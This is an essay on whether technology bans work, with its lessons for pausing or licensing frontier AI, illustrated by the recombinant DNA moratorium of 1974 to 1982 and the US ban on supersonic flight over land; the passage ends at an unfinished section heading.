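# Technology bans and staged approval: the historical record and what it implies for frontier AI

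## The claim that bans fail, and how to test it

A technology ban is a rule by a government, a group of governments or a profession that forbids people to develop, make, sell or use a particular technology. Staged approval, the usual alternative, lets people use a technology only in steps, as its sponsor supplies evidence that it is safe enough. Societies have at various times outlawed crossbows, blood transfusions and television, and most countries now let a company sell a new medicine only after an agency has reviewed trials of it. Proposals to pause or license frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have revived an old argument about such rules. Many opponents of a pause hold that bans on technology do not work.

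### The futility argument

The strong version of the claim rests on competition. A technology that gives its owner a large economic or military advantage attracts many developers, and several of them can usually build it at about the same time. No authority can stop them all, so a developer who stops changes who builds the technology but not whether it gets built. The developers most willing to stop are also those most worried about the dangers, so when they stop, they leave the work to people who worry less. If this reasoning is right, a careful developer does more good by carrying on.

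In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he wrote, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would keep going, and he saw no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop.

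Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, extend the claim to technology in general. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They conclude that inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites do, no matter who abstains. This evidence bears much more on whether somebody will invent a technology than on whether people will go on making and selling it illegally, since nobody had banned aluminium or the telephone. Their examples of failed control are more relevant. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early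 nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within five years.

The same authors accept exceptions. They write that governments can easily restrain a technology when a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price, and they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States this way. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but add that any competitive advantage from cloning would take decades to appear. Their claim is therefore narrower, that restraint fails against technologies offering "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and a successful ban on a product with a good substitute does not refute it.

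The writer Kevin Kelly had made a more purely historical case two decades earlier, in *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006). He searched the last 1,000 years for official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group, and found about 40. He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, saw that newer bans were shorter, and concluded that prohibitions are in effect postponements. But his chart omits bans still in force, which may well include the most durable ones. Because he drew it in 2006, a ban from 1976 could appear only if it had lasted thirty years or less, and a ban from 1996 only if it had lasted ten or less, so recent bans would look short even if bans in general had not become shorter.

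In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the competitive part of the argument with two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the absorption of what the leader has already discovered. At the start, diffusion supplies about 81 percent of the follower's progress. When the leader halts, that help fades as the gap closes, so the follower takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. In the model, some domestic safety rules that lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

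So far the model supports the futility argument, but the result changes when both countries stop. Neither then loses ground to an advancing rival, both run less risk, and both are better off, provided that each can detect and answer a secret advance by the other. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome. Gan took the numbers from a scenario and assumed the payoffs, so the model cannot show which outcome real governments would reach. It does separate the claim that a country loses by stopping alone, which is close to arithmetic, from the claim that rivals will never stop together, which is about history. The futility argument tends to merge the two. Gan cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as cases where rivals did stop together.

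### The opposite claim

Other writers hold that history is full of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists examples from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (October 2025) replies to the Mechanize essay. It rejects total technological determinism, the belief that the course of invention is fixed whatever people choose, and argues that societies can speed up some technologies ahead of others. An essay from the University of Michigan School of Information in favour of bans cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has helped limit an 80-year-old weapon to eight or nine countries.

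Barnett and colleagues cite the same weapon as proof that control fails, because many countries built it and kept their stockpiles. Both descriptions are accurate, but Barnett and colleagues compare the number of nuclear states with zero, while the other side compares it with the number of states that could have built a bomb.

The word "delay" causes a similar problem. People who call bans futile usually grant that a ban can postpone a technology. But anyone can describe a ban still in force as a postponement that has not ended, so the claim that bans only delay cannot be disproved until its proponent says how long the delay will last. Delay may also be what the makers of a rule want. Kelly himself noted in The Technium that some people hope to find a better replacement while a ban delays a technology.

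Someone can reject a halt and still support other controls. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory outside testing for AI models above a threshold of computing power, with a government power to block releases, modeled on aircraft regulation. Approval rules face a milder form of the same objection, because rivals abroad can use the time that testing takes. Amodei's answer, from his earlier essay, is to deny rivals advanced chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully.

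### Four forms of restraint

Most rules that people call bans take one of four forms. The forms differ in how the ban ends and in who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must show that a product is safe, or that it is dangerous, before the rule changes in their favour.

| Form | What it does | How it ends | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Stops an activity temporarily, with or without stated conditions for resuming | On a set date, when the conditions hold, or when its makers decide | Depends on the conditions; where there are none, nobody in particular |
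| Prohibition (ban) | Forbids an activity, with no built-in end | Only through a new decision | Usually the authority, before the rule begins; afterwards, whoever wants it lifted |
| Phase-out | Reaches a ban through scheduled cuts in production or use | The schedule ends and the ban remains | The authority, before the schedule begins; afterwards, users who ask for more time |
| Conditional approval regime | Forbids an activity until its sponsor supplies specified evidence and an authority permits it, often in stages | Separately for each product | The sponsor |

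The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever carries it loses if nobody knows the answer. In the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must in most cases demonstrate that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Regulators can therefore keep a new pesticide off the market while an ordinary household product about which equally little is known stays on sale. The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a possible serious harm before the science has settled. They may also require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide this case by case.

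Actual rules often combine these forms. In 2019 a group of scientists called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to produce a child who will pass the change on. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described the proposal as a temporary stop with no firm expiry. The scientists' text, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, called for a fixed period with no clinical use at all and a voluntary commitment by nations not to approve any use "unless certain conditions are met". After the fixed period, the moratorium would in effect have become a conditional approval regime.

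The four categories are more useful as points on a scale. An exemption is a permitted use inside a general ban, and a ban with exemptions has the same structure as an approval regime, because the activity is unlawful unless an authority has allowed it. American administrative law already treats them alike. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) points out that the federal definition of a "license" covers approvals, certificates and statutory exemptions. A general permit allows anyone who meets standing conditions to go ahead, so it comes close to a plain exemption. An agency grants a specific permit to one applicant after looking at one project, which comes close to a ban with rare exceptions. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses both kinds to control the dredging and filling of waters. A review in Jotwell concludes that the gap between general and specific permits is usually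 more important than the gap between either one and the non-permit rule closest to it.

The European chemicals law REACH shows that a rule's practical effect can differ greatly from its form. A comparison on ESCIES, an information service for the European space industry, describes the law's two main instruments. Under a "restriction", public authorities must first justify the rule. Under "authorisation", a company that wants to keep using a listed substance after a cut-off date must justify its use. A restriction may be an outright ban or may only set conditions such as labelling, according to a companion document on ESCIES, so it can be milder than its name suggests. Authorisation looks stricter on paper, because the applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risks or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists.

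A company that applies in time may keep using the substance until the European Commission decides, and any new conditions on use take effect only then. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare a draft decision, against a legal limit of three, and that some procedures lasted up to 54 months in total. So for companies that had applied in time, a ban with exemptions worked for years as permission. An approval regime can also come close to a prohibition if the authority hardly ever approves anything.

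### Four questions for every case

Kelly measured how long bans lasted, which reveals little about what they did while in force. He acknowledged this and called their effectiveness during that time a much harder question. Dividing it into four narrower questions makes it manageable.

1. Did the covered activity stop? Only the activity that the rule names counts. The germline proposal of 2019 left laboratory research alone, as well as treatments that alter a patient's body cells without affecting descendants, so neither would have been a breach.

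2. Did the activity move elsewhere? It may cross a border, go underground, or reappear as a slightly different product that the rule does not mention. British machinery exports are an example of the first two at once.

3. What was lost by stopping? This is the hardest to answer, because the losses are things that never happened. CITP's *Serendipity*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives the telegraph as an example. People could see early on that it would change news and finance. It also made weather prediction possible, and an official weighing up a telegraph ban at the start would probably have left that out of the account.

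4. Could the rule change when the evidence did? A good rule can loosen if the danger turns out to be small and tighten if it turns out to be large. Without some procedure for review, a rule that was sensible when lawmakers adopted it can outlive its reasons.

Whether people stopped an activity or moved it elsewhere is evidence about compliance. Judging whether stopping was worthwhile requires comparing the harm avoided with the good forgone. High compliance doesn't guarantee a benefit. For centuries, inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and there is no sign that this protected anyone. A ban can also do good when some people ignore it. If one in ten sellers ignores a ban on a poisonous product, the ban may still prevent most of the poisonings.

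Critics and defenders of bans both tend to infer whether a ban did good from whether people obeyed it. The argument that bans fail is about compliance, so even if it were entirely correct, a partly obeyed ban might still have done some good. Similarly, a list of technologies that nobody built is evidence that restraint is possible, but whether the world is better off without each one needs a separate argument.

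### Six cases, and a warning about them

Six cases are documented well enough to ask all four questions of each. In 1974 molecular biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, then replaced the pause with safety rules that loosened over the following years. The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, basing the limit on speed rather than on the noise people heard on the ground. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, while manufacturers developed substitutes. Attempts to outlaw blinding lasers, poison gas and unrestricted submarine warfare have had very uneven results. Heritable genome editing, the subject of the 2019 proposal, raises the problem of enforcing a rule across many countries when no single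 body has authority over them all. New medicines are the standard example of staged approval, since a company must take a drug through successive trials in people before selling it.

These cases are famous, and famous cases are a biased sample. Maas argued in Verfassungsblog that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember failures of arms control, while a weapon that nobody built ends up as a footnote. But he acknowledged that developers sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it would not work or would cost too much, and a list of abandoned projects can make such decisions look like caution. Somebody adopted a rule in each of the six cases, so they also leave out proposed bans that were never adopted. Even basic facts can be uncertain. Kelly put the length of Japan's ban on firearms at a century, and Maas put it at 250 years.

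One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that bans always fail. Three successes in six cases would not mean that half of all bans succeed. Estimating the success rate would require counting bans still in force and technologies that nobody built, and unbuilt technologies leave few records.

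## Ending a pause: recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain genetic experiments, and stated in advance what would end the pause. Their colleagues complied, and an international meeting ended the moratorium seven months later. The officials who issued the safety rules that replaced it in 1976 set no procedure for changing them. The committee that drafted the rules began rewriting them after about six months, but they hardly changed for two and a half years. By the summer of 1981 the US government had exempted most of the research from the rules.

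### The technique and the feared hazards

To make recombinant DNA, biologists usually begin with plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry and that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. A researcher takes a plasmid out of a bacterium and cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The same enzyme cuts DNA from another organism, such as a frog, and leaves matching ends, so a piece of frog DNA can fill the gap in the loop. The researcher then puts the loop back into a bacterium, which passes a copy to each of its descendants. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the foreign DNA usually makes up less than one part in a thousand of the cell's total, so the result is a bacterium with roughly one extra gene.

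Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, particularly K-12, a strain taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists therefore feared that a laboratory worker might swallow altered bacteria and that a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer might spread from there.

The cancer worry came from one project. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to grow the virus's genes in *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was angry at first, but he stopped the experiment after consulting friends and colleagues. In an old interview replayed in the Science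 History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he said he would have taken the risk alone but doubted his right to impose it on the people around him.

Simpler methods soon made one laboratory's caution insufficient. Mertz cut the number of enzymes needed from six to two, and in 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to join plasmids and copy them in bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some scientists who then requested plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Participants at a research conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy appointed Berg to lead a committee.

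### A moratorium with an exit

The committee answered in a letter published in scientific journals, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 covered new plasmids that would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or combinations of resistance unknown in nature. Type 2 covered joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Other recombinant work could continue, though the committee urged colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

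Under the letter's terms, scientists could resume once they had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate methods for preventing the spread of the altered DNA. The moratorium could therefore end while the size of the danger was still unknown, if scientists could contain it. The committee also proposed an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

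The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 participants. Fredrickson (1991), who became director of the NIH a few months after it, reconstructed it in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* from the tape recordings and other records. Little new evidence about the danger had appeared by the time of the meeting. When James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group wanted, the molecular biologist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

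Participants made progress on containment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on disabling the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. Some participants worked late that night and by morning had a design for a safer virus to carry genes. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described who might be liable for an accident, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Participants accepted it at noon on 27 February, with four or five voting against. Watson and Cohen were among those opposed, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

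The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of estimated risk to four levels of protection.

| Risk level | Experiments | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory | Existing strains |
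| Low | New combinations that seem unlikely to make the organism more harmful | Limited access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing strains until safer ones appear |
| Moderate | A real chance of a new agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters and air pressure below that of the surroundings | Strains with clearly weakened ability to multiply outside |
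| High | Possible effects that could be severe | Air locks, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains whose growth the laboratory can confine |

Work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products all stayed off limits. Part of the original moratorium therefore remained in force after Asilomar, while tumour-virus DNA moved into the moderate category. Berg and colleagues described the ratings as interim and said later experience might raise or lower them.

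### One experiment under changing rules

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They required every permitted experiment to have a grade on two scales, which Singer (1977) describes in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated facility where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard K-12 strain. EK2 strains were so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 strains were EK2 strains that had also passed tests in animals.

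In a shotgun experiment, a biologist might look for a monkey gene by cutting up all the DNA in a monkey's cells and putting the fragments into K-12. Biologists worried that the random pieces might include a hidden virus able to infect people. The table shows the requirements for this experiment over time.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Not deferred unless it used viral DNA, but scientists should weigh it carefully |
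| February 1975 | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria |
| June 1976 | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| December 1978 | New guidelines with generally lower containment |
| January and November 1980 | Further cuts for work in K-12, and less need to notify the NIH |
| July 1981 | Exempt, along with other research in K-12 |

The containment requirement became stricter before it was relaxed. In early 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for certification, so the experiment could be done only in one of the few P4 laboratories. For this biologist, the 1974 moratorium was milder than the rules that replaced it, and the restrictions lasted longer than the moratorium's seven months.

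The 1976 guidelines also let a researcher qualify for a lower level of containment. Someone who had isolated a single fragment from the shotgun mixture, analysed it rigorously and shown that it carried no harmful genes could continue at P2 with EK1. This was a small conditional approval regime inside the larger one, with the burden of proof on the researcher. Relaxing the rule for everyone took far longer.

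### The missing procedure

The 1976 guidelines promised, in their statement of principles, a review at least once a year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* therefore says they provided for amendment. But Fredrickson conceded in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that "we did not incorporate mechanisms for revision." The two accounts are compatible, because a promise to review a rule does not settle who may propose a change, who must hear objections, or when a decision is due. Officials also had no discretion to make minor adjustments, and Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" while the science grew.

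The evidence for loosening the NIH guidelines arrived early. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new findings about K-12 and agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH published a proposed revision that September and held a hearing in December. In July 1978 it published another version, 136 pages long with its supporting documents, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. After a second hearing, new guidelines appeared in December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argued in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that without an agreed way of changing the rules, even proposing a revision may have looked like a violation.

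The new version fixed this. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and the NIH director decided. Talbot counted a revision about every three months from then on. The largest, in July 1981, followed a letter from members of the local biosafety committees that supervised the work at each institution. That revision exempted research in K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress (Johnson, 1982).

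Johnson also records that in April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a plan by Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision. Her plan kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments. The NIH published this version in April 1982. Walters judged that by then the committee had essentially finished the task set for it at Asilomar.

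### Why scientists complied

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that all scientists kept to the moratorium, including some who disagreed with it. Few people could do the experiments, and those who could knew one another, met at the same conferences and shared enzymes and plasmids. Breaking the moratorium in secret would also have brought little reward, since scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it.

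The people asking for restraint were giving something up themselves. Boyer and Cohen, whose method had prompted the concern, both signed the letter. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, told colleagues that he would stop the Type 1 experiments he already had under way. The pause also affected people who had no say in it. Mertz, then a graduate student, recalls in the Science History Institute's account that she found the halt to her project distressing.

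The pause was short, and everyone knew that a meeting would follow. Goodwill alone might not have held for long. Fredrickson wrote that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He gave this as one reason for issuing the guidelines before the NIH had completed the legally required environmental review.

The risk of losing funding explains compliance with the guidelines better than compliance with the moratorium, because the 1974 letter carried no penalty. The federal government funded most recombinant DNA research, and Walters pointed out that researchers knew they could lose their grants if they broke the guidelines. Companies did not depend on federal grants. In 1977, members of Congress introduced a series of bills to extend the rules to industry, but none reached a vote in the full House or Senate. Most firms complied voluntarily, according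 to Johnson, and the prospect of a law may have encouraged them.

The funding threat was tested in 1980, when Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. Nobody had authorised the treatments, which he carried out in Israel and Italy. An NIH committee found that he had violated both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal regulations protecting human subjects. Fredrickson imposed the penalties it recommended, which affected Cline's existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years. The NIH could penalise Cline for work done abroad because it funded him at home, and it would have had no such power over a privately funded researcher.

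Local governments could go beyond the federal rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Like the scientists' moratorium, the city's came with a body to propose how to end it. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council adopted its report the next month.

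### What the restraint cost

Walters estimated that Asilomar and the advisory committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most, and he thought the caution behind the delay was at least partly a prudent response to reasonable worries. His figure is an informed guess, since he had helped to run the system but gave no calculation. Progress under the guidelines is consistent with his estimate. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made human-type proteins in bacteria, including insulin, growth hormone and interferon, though this does not show how much sooner they would have done so without the rules.

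Fredrickson complained in his memoir that the rules adopted after Asilomar severely limited experiments and "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". To find out whether bacteria carrying dangerous DNA could harm an animal, biologists had to make such bacteria. Under the 1976 guidelines, cloning DNA from an animal virus in *E. coli* generally required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so it needed the same scarce laboratories as the monkey experiment. Opponents sued in 1977 to block a risk study planned by two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin. The government won the case in March 1978. The NIH did not publish a plan for a full programme of risk-assessment experiments until 1979, after the first large relaxation of the guidelines.

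Much of the evidence behind that relaxation did not depend on forbidden experiments. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British specialists in gut bacteria, had presented findings that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other intestinal bacteria. Fredrickson acknowledged that the molecular biologists who drew up the guidelines should have brought in experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Their absence probably caused more delay than any shortage of data.

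### Was the hazard imaginary, and who should have decided?

Some critics think the episode was a response to a danger that did not exist. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that an altered bacterium would compete poorly with natural ones and so posed no risk to the public. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without anyone demonstrating a hazard. Grace adds that DNA often moves between species in nature, which biologists did not know in 1975.

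Walters replied that a decision has to be judged by what people knew when they made it, and that in 1973 or 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm. This is a good defence of the moratorium, which was brief and covered a small set of experiments. It is a weaker defence of keeping the rules unchanged in the years after Falmouth, when the experts had already reached agreement. Grace notes that Asilomar had one benefit that did not depend on the hazard being real, which was better physical safety in laboratories at a time when many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes. Berg later named this among Asilomar's most important results.

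Other critics thought the scientists were too lenient. *Regulating Biotechnology Research* (1987) quotes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who wrote in *Science* in 1976 of Dr. Frankenstein's "little biological monsters". Singer and Berg disputed his arguments in the same journal. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on the judgment of scientists, because there was little experience to go on. If so, it mattered which scientists made those judgments and who oversaw them.

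An open letter handed out at Asilomar by Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, made that objection. The signers did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Berg had chosen the participants, and Walters conceded that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private. He thought the advisory committee later made up for this by meeting in public and publishing its records. The committee began with 14 scientists, and the 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. The Cambridge board also suggests that public involvement need not have stopped the research, though one city is not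 enough to prove it.

The organisers had also excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. The Science History Institute's anniversary account starts before Berg, with Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard biologist who isolated a gene in 1969 and then warned the press about how others might misuse such work. The zoologist Matthew Cobb argues there that people should ask whether it is right to take each new step in science. Asilomar dealt with the narrower question of how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, which made agreement possible in four days. The advisory committee returned to weapons in June 1982 and decided against adding a prohibition to the guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 international convention on biological weapons already covered recombinant DNA.

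## Choosing what to forbid: supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the United States banned civil flight faster than sound over its territory. The government wanted to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, but it did this by limiting speed. A manufacturer that halved the loudness of its aircraft's boom still had to obey the same limit. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, proposed replacing the speed limit with a limit on the boom.

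### How an aircraft makes a boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure changes it makes in the air, and these pile up into shock waves along its length. As the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains, the shock waves usually merge into two on the way down, one from the nose and one from the tail, and a listener hears a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles could disturb people along the whole route.

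Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the amount by which it briefly raises the air pressure. Ordinary air pressure is about 2,100 pounds per square foot, and the boom of a supersonic airliner adds one or two. The increase is tiny, but it startles people and rattles windows because it arrives within a few milliseconds.

A large, heavy aircraft disturbs more air and makes a stronger boom. Flying higher weakens the boom because the shock waves spread out on the way down. A long, slender aircraft can keep its shock waves from merging, so people below hear a softer thump. The weather also bends and distorts shock waves, so two identical flights can produce different booms on different days.

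### Oklahoma City, 1964

In the 1960s the federal government was funding the development of an American supersonic airliner and needed to know whether the public would tolerate its sonic booms. From February to July 1964, Air Force jets made eight booms a day over Oklahoma City, 1,253 in all. According to Slate (2014), the FAA chose the city without asking its residents or elected officials. It had reason to expect a friendly reception, since a quarter of local jobs were in aircraft manufacturing. The Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. The FAA received 655 complaints in the first week.

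For *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (1965), Borsky's team from the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times, without telling them that the survey was about booms.

| Period in 1964 | Typical boom within 8 miles of the flight path (pounds per square foot) | More than a little annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
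|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

The percentages leave out the 29 percent of residents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed. Those people reported less annoyance, so the table probably overstates annoyance across the city.

The FAA's complaint centre received 12,389 calls and letters (Clark 2014, *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study*). But Borsky found that only one in twelve seriously annoyed people had contacted the FAA, partly because 70 percent of residents did not know where to complain. Residents also filed 4,530 damage claims, and about four in ten believed that booms had harmed their homes. Engineers who monitored test houses found nothing worse than paint cracking faster in two of them.

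Annoyance rose over the six months, but the booms also grew stronger, so the cause was unclear. Borsky compared neighbourhoods at different distances from the flight path that had experienced similar booms in different months. Annoyance was nearly identical, at 37 or 38 percent, which suggests that people were reacting to stronger booms rather than simply losing patience. In a commentary printed with Borsky's report, John Dunning, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on sonic booms, and Gordon Bain of the FAA were less sure, because public reaction had not changed when the Air Force weakened the scheduled booms for a time in July. They also asked how large a majority would have to accept the booms before the government could call them acceptable. The survey could not answer that question, and it had not tested booms at night.

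### A speed limit for a noise problem

The FAA proposed the speed limit in April 1970. Congress stopped funding the airliner in March 1971, amid objections to its cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere, and the FAA adopted the rule two years later. The final rule therefore did not end the American programme, though everyone involved had known it might be coming.

The rule banned civil aircraft from flying in the United States "at a true flight mach number greater than 1" without special authorisation. A Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. The ban also applied over territorial waters. It did not cover military aircraft, because the underlying law gave the FAA authority only over civil ones.

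The FAA had considered regulating the boom itself, and in its Federal Register notice of March 1973 it responded to a request to do so. Nobody knew what overpressure the public would accept, so the agency had no number to put in a rule. Pilots also had no instrument for detecting how strong a boom they were sending to the ground, but they did have a machmeter, which shows immediately whether an aircraft is over the speed limit.

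The notice placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly supersonically. The FAA refused to let airlines use their regular routes as experimental boom corridors, since this would have shifted the risk to the people underneath. It allowed test flights in designated areas and offered a permit for flights elsewhere if the applicant showed that no "measurable" boom would reach the ground under any foreseeable conditions. The agency chose "measurable" over "audible" because a boom too faint to hear in one kind of weather might be heard in another. On paper, this permit exempted aircraft from the ban, but an aircraft with a quieter boom that still reached the ground could not qualify.

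One commenter warned that this would make small supersonic aircraft impossible to finance, because a company would have to pay for a design and a prototype before learning whether the aircraft would be allowed to fly. The FAA answered that companies should weigh that risk against the size of the market. It had also decided to act early to deter manufacturers from designing airliners on the assumption that the government would eventually permit regular booms over land.

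### Forbidding the activity or limiting the harm

A rule can forbid an activity that causes harm, or it can set a limit on the harm and let people decide how to stay under it. A speed limit is the first kind. It is easy to check and hard to dispute, and it works even when nobody understands the harm very well, but it gives manufacturers no reason to spend money on a quieter design.

The FAA has long regulated the noise of ordinary jets by setting limits for takeoff and landing, which it has tightened in numbered stages, from Stage 1 in the 1970s to Stage 5 today. A manufacturer that meets the current limit can sell its aircraft, and the agency can lower the limit as engines improve. But such a rule needs an acceptable noise level, a measurement that reflects what people hear, and a way to check whether flights comply. Takeoff noise is concentrated around airports, where microphones can record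 it. A sonic boom reaches people along an entire route, and in 1973 the FAA had none of these three things for booms.

A ban on an activity can also prevent harms it was not meant to address. Commenters on the 1970 proposal worried about airport noise and exhaust in the upper atmosphere, and the FAA replied that other rules would deal with both. The speed limit nevertheless reduced those harms over the United States by keeping supersonic airliners away, which a limit on booms alone would not do.

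The choice also moved supersonic passenger flights over the ocean, but people on the coast still heard booms from aircraft outside American waters. In 1978 the FAA therefore extended the rule to supersonic flights going to or from American airports, even when they were offshore.

### Did the ban kill an industry?

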